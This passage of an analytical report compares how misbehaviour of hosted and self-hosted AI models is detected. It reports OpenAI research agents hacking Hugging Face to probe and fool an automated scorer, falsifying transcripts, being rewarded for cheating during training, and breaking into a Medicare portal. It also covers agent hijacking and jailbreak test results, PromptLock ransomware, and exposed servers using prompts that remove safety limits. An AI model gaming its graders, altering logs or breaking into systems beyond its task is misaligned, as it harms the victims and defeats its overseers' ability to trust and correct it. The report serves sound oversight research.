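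Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that appeared impossible, so they were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. OpenAI's technical report, however, also draws on the transcripts and describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Hugging Face had worked out most of either explanation from the agents' actions alone. Access to the reasoning helped most with identifying the motive, though the people who had read it disagreed about what the motive was.

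Other findings depended on data that only OpenAI had. In all of OpenAI's attempts, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests a cause that OpenAI can fix by removing or repairing tasks that can't be done.

OpenAI also searched the records of the research model's training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of computer systems had increased during training, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs in this way, although it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or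 months.

Agents tried to alter the transcripts to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were partly false, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records or different attempts.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the missed warnings to the same standard. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. That left out the events of May and most of what followed the June 27 alert. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope.

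### If a customer had run the agents

A developer that releases its models only as downloads still trains and tests them on its own machines. OpenAI would therefore have had the same records of these incidents even if it had never hosted a model for a customer.

A company running a comparable agent on its own hardware would hold the logs if it had set up the software to save them, and it might have few enough runs for an employee to read some. But people tend to check an agent's work when the result looks wrong. If an agent finds the right figure for medical spending in a closed part of a government portal, the person who asked for it has little reason to check where it came from.

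A company that hosts the model itself might also lack some safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. The self-hosting company would get that protection only if the developer supplied it and the company kept it switched on. Without it, an agent would be closer to the ones in OpenAI's tests.

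Hugging Face would still have noticed the intrusion through its own telemetry, and could then have followed the server names to the company responsible. The company might have admitted what happened, or its lawyers might have advised it to say very little, and Hugging Face might never have learned which model was involved. A break-in like the one at Medicare would probably have gone unnoticed, because the portal's operators saw nothing and no developer could have reviewed the run later.

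Running a model locally made one part of the Hugging Face investigation easier. The company first tried hosted models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network. A customer investigating its own agent could also run a model locally.

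That customer could switch the agent off within minutes, but other companies running the same model wouldn't hear about the problem unless the customer or a victim reported it. If the customer gave the developer a full transcript, the developer could search its own training records for the cause and offer everyone a corrected model, which each company would then have to install. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to stop all training and use of its research model by July 25 because it held the copies. Its delay over Medicare shows that a developer with all the evidence can still be slow to tell the people affected.

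On an air-gapped network, an agent that stayed inside could harm only the customer's own systems. No outside company would notice the attack the way Hugging Face did, so the customer's first sign of trouble might be an outage like the one on July 4. OpenAI's responders repaired that outage without stopping the agents for long.

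## Faults and misuse found in models on users' own hardware

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, can learn from conversations in its own app, but it receives no data from the copies of its models that other people run. Outsiders have found serious faults in the published models by testing them, without seeing any user's conversations. They have learned less about misuse, and much of what they know about it comes from servers that their owners carelessly left open to the internet.

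### Trigger words in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike then tested whether politically sensitive subjects affected the code R1 wrote. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt. In one version, they told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which was irrelevant to the task. They ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

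A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike checked this scorer against a human annotator on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without trigger words, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

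Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and we treat them all as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375.

The rise of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence for a single prompt chosen in advance. But with 120 altered prompts compared with the baseline, chance would produce three or four such gaps. The finding is more convincing than this suggests, because the less secure code was concentrated among subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

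CrowdStrike published baseline rates for some other models but not their rates with trigger words, so a Lawfare commentary could only assume that those models had done better.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web app for Uyghurs. R1 built a working app with a sign-up form and an administrators' panel, but the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. The researchers repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

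R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Someone testing only DeepSeek's app could not have told whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so it could rule out a filter and conclude that the refusal came from the model.

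CrowdStrike could not establish why the code got worse. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese content rules, and that R1 formed negative associations with certain names as a side effect. Testing this idea would require DeepSeek's training records.

Telemetry would probably not have revealed the fault sooner. Insecure code often works, so users have little reason to complain. In one example, R1's flawed payment code came with a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. To find the pattern in its own logs, DeepSeek would have had to score the code for security and compare the scores by the political subject of the request. If it had thought to do that, it could have run CrowdStrike's test before release, without any users.

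### Government tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

The US government also tests Chinese open-weight models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

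One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

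CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Some of these gaps may come from the services around the models, since a hosted model can have classifiers that check each request and raw weights come without them. The comparison can still help a company decide whether to run DeepSeek itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of DeepSeek's training. The announcement also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Anyone who suspects bias can test the same DeepSeek weights, although some of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

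CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on June 16, 2026, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, which helps rule out installation faults like the one that crippled Kimi K2 on vLLM.

None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software weakness. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, which were tested with their outer safeguards switched on.

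A model that rarely refuses can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

CAISI cautions that its safeguard results measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. A person with the weights can also remove the refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models* (2026) reports that university researchers and FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

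### The argument from outside examination

Supporters of open weights argue that many independent examiners are better than one developer checking its own work. The developer can't alter a downloaded model partway through a study, so a second team can repeat an experiment on identical files and dispute the result. It also can't cut off a critic's access by closing their account.

A simple calculation shows why numbers might help. If 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is

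1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Outsiders can also check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, according to the company's own figures. CAISI (2026) tested the weights on benchmarks, some of them private, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Some of this work, such as the independent tests of sycophancy, was done through apps and APIs and did not need the weights. Weights matter most when a researcher wants to test the model without the filters around it, as CrowdStrike did, or to preserve a version that the developer might withdraw.

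The 88% figure is too optimistic, because teams often share the same benchmarks and suspicions. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were somewhat easy to anticipate. Even a test for an expected bias can miss much of it if the test is in the wrong language. CAISI found that answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

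Examiners also can't see how people use the model. CrowdStrike's Tibet result implies about 8 extra vulnerable answers per 100 requests of that kind, but nobody outside knows how common such requests are. In a hypothetical 10 million coding requests to R1, the trigger would cause about 8 extra vulnerable answers if it appeared in 1 in 100,000 requests, and about 8,200 if it appeared in 1 in 100. A host could count these requests on its own service.

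Download counts are the closest public substitute for usage data. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But these counts don't show how much the models are used, since a single download may serve an entire company or never be run.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss and PromptLock

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

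OpenAI therefore tried to anticipate the worst misuse before release. Its staff retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to help with biological, chemical and cyber threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold in those areas. OpenAI also found that, on most of its biological evaluations, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained version.

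Tests like these estimate the most harm someone could do with a model, but can't show what people will do with it. OpenAI also warned that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted services.

Three weeks after the release, on August 26 according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to ESET (2025), PromptLock sent built-in instructions to a local copy of gpt-oss-20b and then ran the code that the model wrote.

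ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files for antivirus programs to scan. ESET had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and thought it was either unfinished or a demonstration.

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a demonstration to study the threat of AI-powered malware, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), said his team had uploaded the program during final testing. ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States.

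NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned of the program's origin two days after its announcement. ESET updated its own report on September 3 to say that the study's authors had contacted it. ESET had identified the model, but it needed the program's creators to identify themselves. If the program had used a hosted model, the host could have looked up the account.

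The PromptLock prototype carried out an attack under controlled conditions, from searching files to writing a ransom note. This shows that the technique can work, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using local models. The researchers left out several features real attackers would want, including the ability to spread through a network.

The discovery is also weak evidence of how often defenders would catch such a program, because its creators had uploaded it to VirusTotal, where security companies look. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and said that no major antivirus product had detected the program. If a criminal kept a similar program off VirusTotal, defenders would have to find it on a victim's computer.

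Hosting Claude gave Anthropic a much better view of a real attacker that summer. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to extort them.

### A scan of exposed local models

Researchers have also searched the internet for self-hosted models. Ollama, the program PromptLock used, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to open it to other machines, and if nothing else protects it, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

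The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. About 13% of the servers produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations, while 36% appeared only once, so the total is much larger than the number available at any one time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a separate search that found about 10,600 exposed servers, of which about 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions (one was "What is your purpose?").

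In the larger scan, the servers most commonly ran versions of Meta's Llama, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. About 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, which let a model operate other software. At least 201 servers used standard instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits.

The researchers could not see users' requests, so they inferred possible uses from the system prompts, which were visible for only about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report on the scan carried by Carrier Management (2026). They judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity. Those prompts belonged to about 2% of all the models observed. The overall share would be about 2% if all the hidden prompts were harmless and about 77% if they were all harmful. The true share is presumably nearer the low end of that range, but it can't be determined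 from the scan.

System prompts are also an imperfect guide to misuse. Someone can write phishing emails with a model instructed only to be a helpful assistant, and a researcher may remove a model's limits to study it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who directs security research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that people were using the exposed models for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". The published results don't document the crimes, though he may well be right.

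The scan also covered an unusual group of owners. It could not detect models run by people who kept Ollama's default setting or by companies behind a firewall, so its results don't show how carefully those owners used their models.

### Decoys and borrowed servers

Some security companies put a decoy server on the internet and record what intruders do with it. The company is running the model, so it can read requests that the model's developer can't see.

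Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys. Two had connected the decoys to automated tools for attacking computer systems. The third was running a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals. On June 12, Sysdig (2026) observed an intruder using someone's misconfigured Ollama server to direct an automated attack tool, and published its findings five days later.

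These cases are much stronger evidence of misuse than the visible system prompts, because the researchers watched the misuse happen. They cannot show how common misuse is. GreyNoise counted 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026, but in one of the two campaigns it describes, attackers were trying to make the servers connect to their own machines, so many of the sessions may have been attacks on the server rather than misuse of the model.

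Decoys also miss people who misuse models on their own machines and never need to connect to anyone else's. Some of these people do describe their local models to a hosted chatbot, as the Chinese surveillance workers did with ChatGPT, but a careful attacker would avoid that too.

### Getting corrections to running copies

The table shows how long after a model's release outside testers published each finding, and what correction followed. The testers don't say when they first saw the results, so the table doesn't show how long detection took.

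| Finding | Published by | Time since model's release | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less secure code after trigger words | CrowdStrike | 10 months | CrowdStrike mentions none |
| R1's weakness against jailbreaks and hijacking | NIST | 8 months | NIST mentions none |
| GLM-5.2's help with building attacks | CAISI | 3 to 5 weeks | CAISI describes none |
| PromptLock's use of gpt-oss-20b | ESET | 3 weeks | ESET published signatures for seven samples |

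Even if DeepSeek had corrected R1, the people running it would have had to install the new version. Some were running smaller models that developers had trained on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one, based on Llama, and found that it often showed even stronger biases than R1. Correcting R1 would not have fixed the smaller model, which would have needed retraining.

A developer can fix a known weakness in its next model, but it may not. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek V4 Pro's predecessor still worked, unchanged, on V4 Pro. The weakness was also present in DeepSeek's API, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it either.

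The signatures for PromptLock let antivirus companies recognise those particular files but did not change gpt-oss-20b. Raz warned that this kind of malware would be hard to track because the model writes different code each time.

An exposed Ollama server is easier to fix because its owner only has to restrict access, but someone has to reach the owner first. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and many others were on home connections, where there may be no security team to contact.

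Researchers also have no clear place to report misuse of an open-weight model. When Reuters asked Meta how people might report such concerns, the company declined to answer but pointed to its protection tools and developer guide. Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers were not responsible for every misuse but had a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them.

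### Closed models on private networks

None of these methods works well for a closed model on a customer's premises. Outsiders can't download the weights, and an internet scan can't reach an air-gapped machine. If an employee uses the model to write malware that never leaves the network, no sample will turn up on VirusTotal. The developer may not be able to see what happens either, which Anthropic told the appeals court was the case with Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems.

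The customer could invite testers in. CAISI already has access to closed models beyond what the public gets. For its GLM-5.2 report, it measured the abilities of GPT-5.5 and two Claude models with their outer safeguards switched off. Testers with security clearance could similarly examine a model on a classified network, but the customer agency would probably decide who could read the results.

The public record is therefore a poor guide to how safe these installations are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain fault. If the model is open-weight, and outsiders would have an 80% chance of finding and publishing the fault within a year, a year without any report lowers the chance that the fault exists to

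0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

In a closed installation, suppose the staff have a 50% chance of noticing the fault, then a 40% chance of tracing it to the model, and then a 5% chance of getting permission to publish. Together that makes a 1% chance of a public report, and a year of silence lowers the chance of a fault only to

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5) ≈ 49.7%.

The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. When a report is very unlikely even if something has gone wrong, we learn almost nothing from not receiving one. Misuse may be even harder to learn about, because the people misusing the model may also control the logs.

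Outsiders can sometimes test a commercial version of the same model, which helps if the fault is in the weights and appears under ordinary conditions. But R1's fault depended on a few words in the system prompt that were unrelated to the task, and a government agency is unlikely to publish its prompts. The agency may also be running an older or modified version of the model.

The agency could run CrowdStrike's kind of test itself without sending any of the answers outside its network. It would need a set of programming tasks, a way to score the code, and two prompts, one neutral and one from its own work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, it would need about 420 answers to each prompt, by the same rule of thumb used for user ratings.
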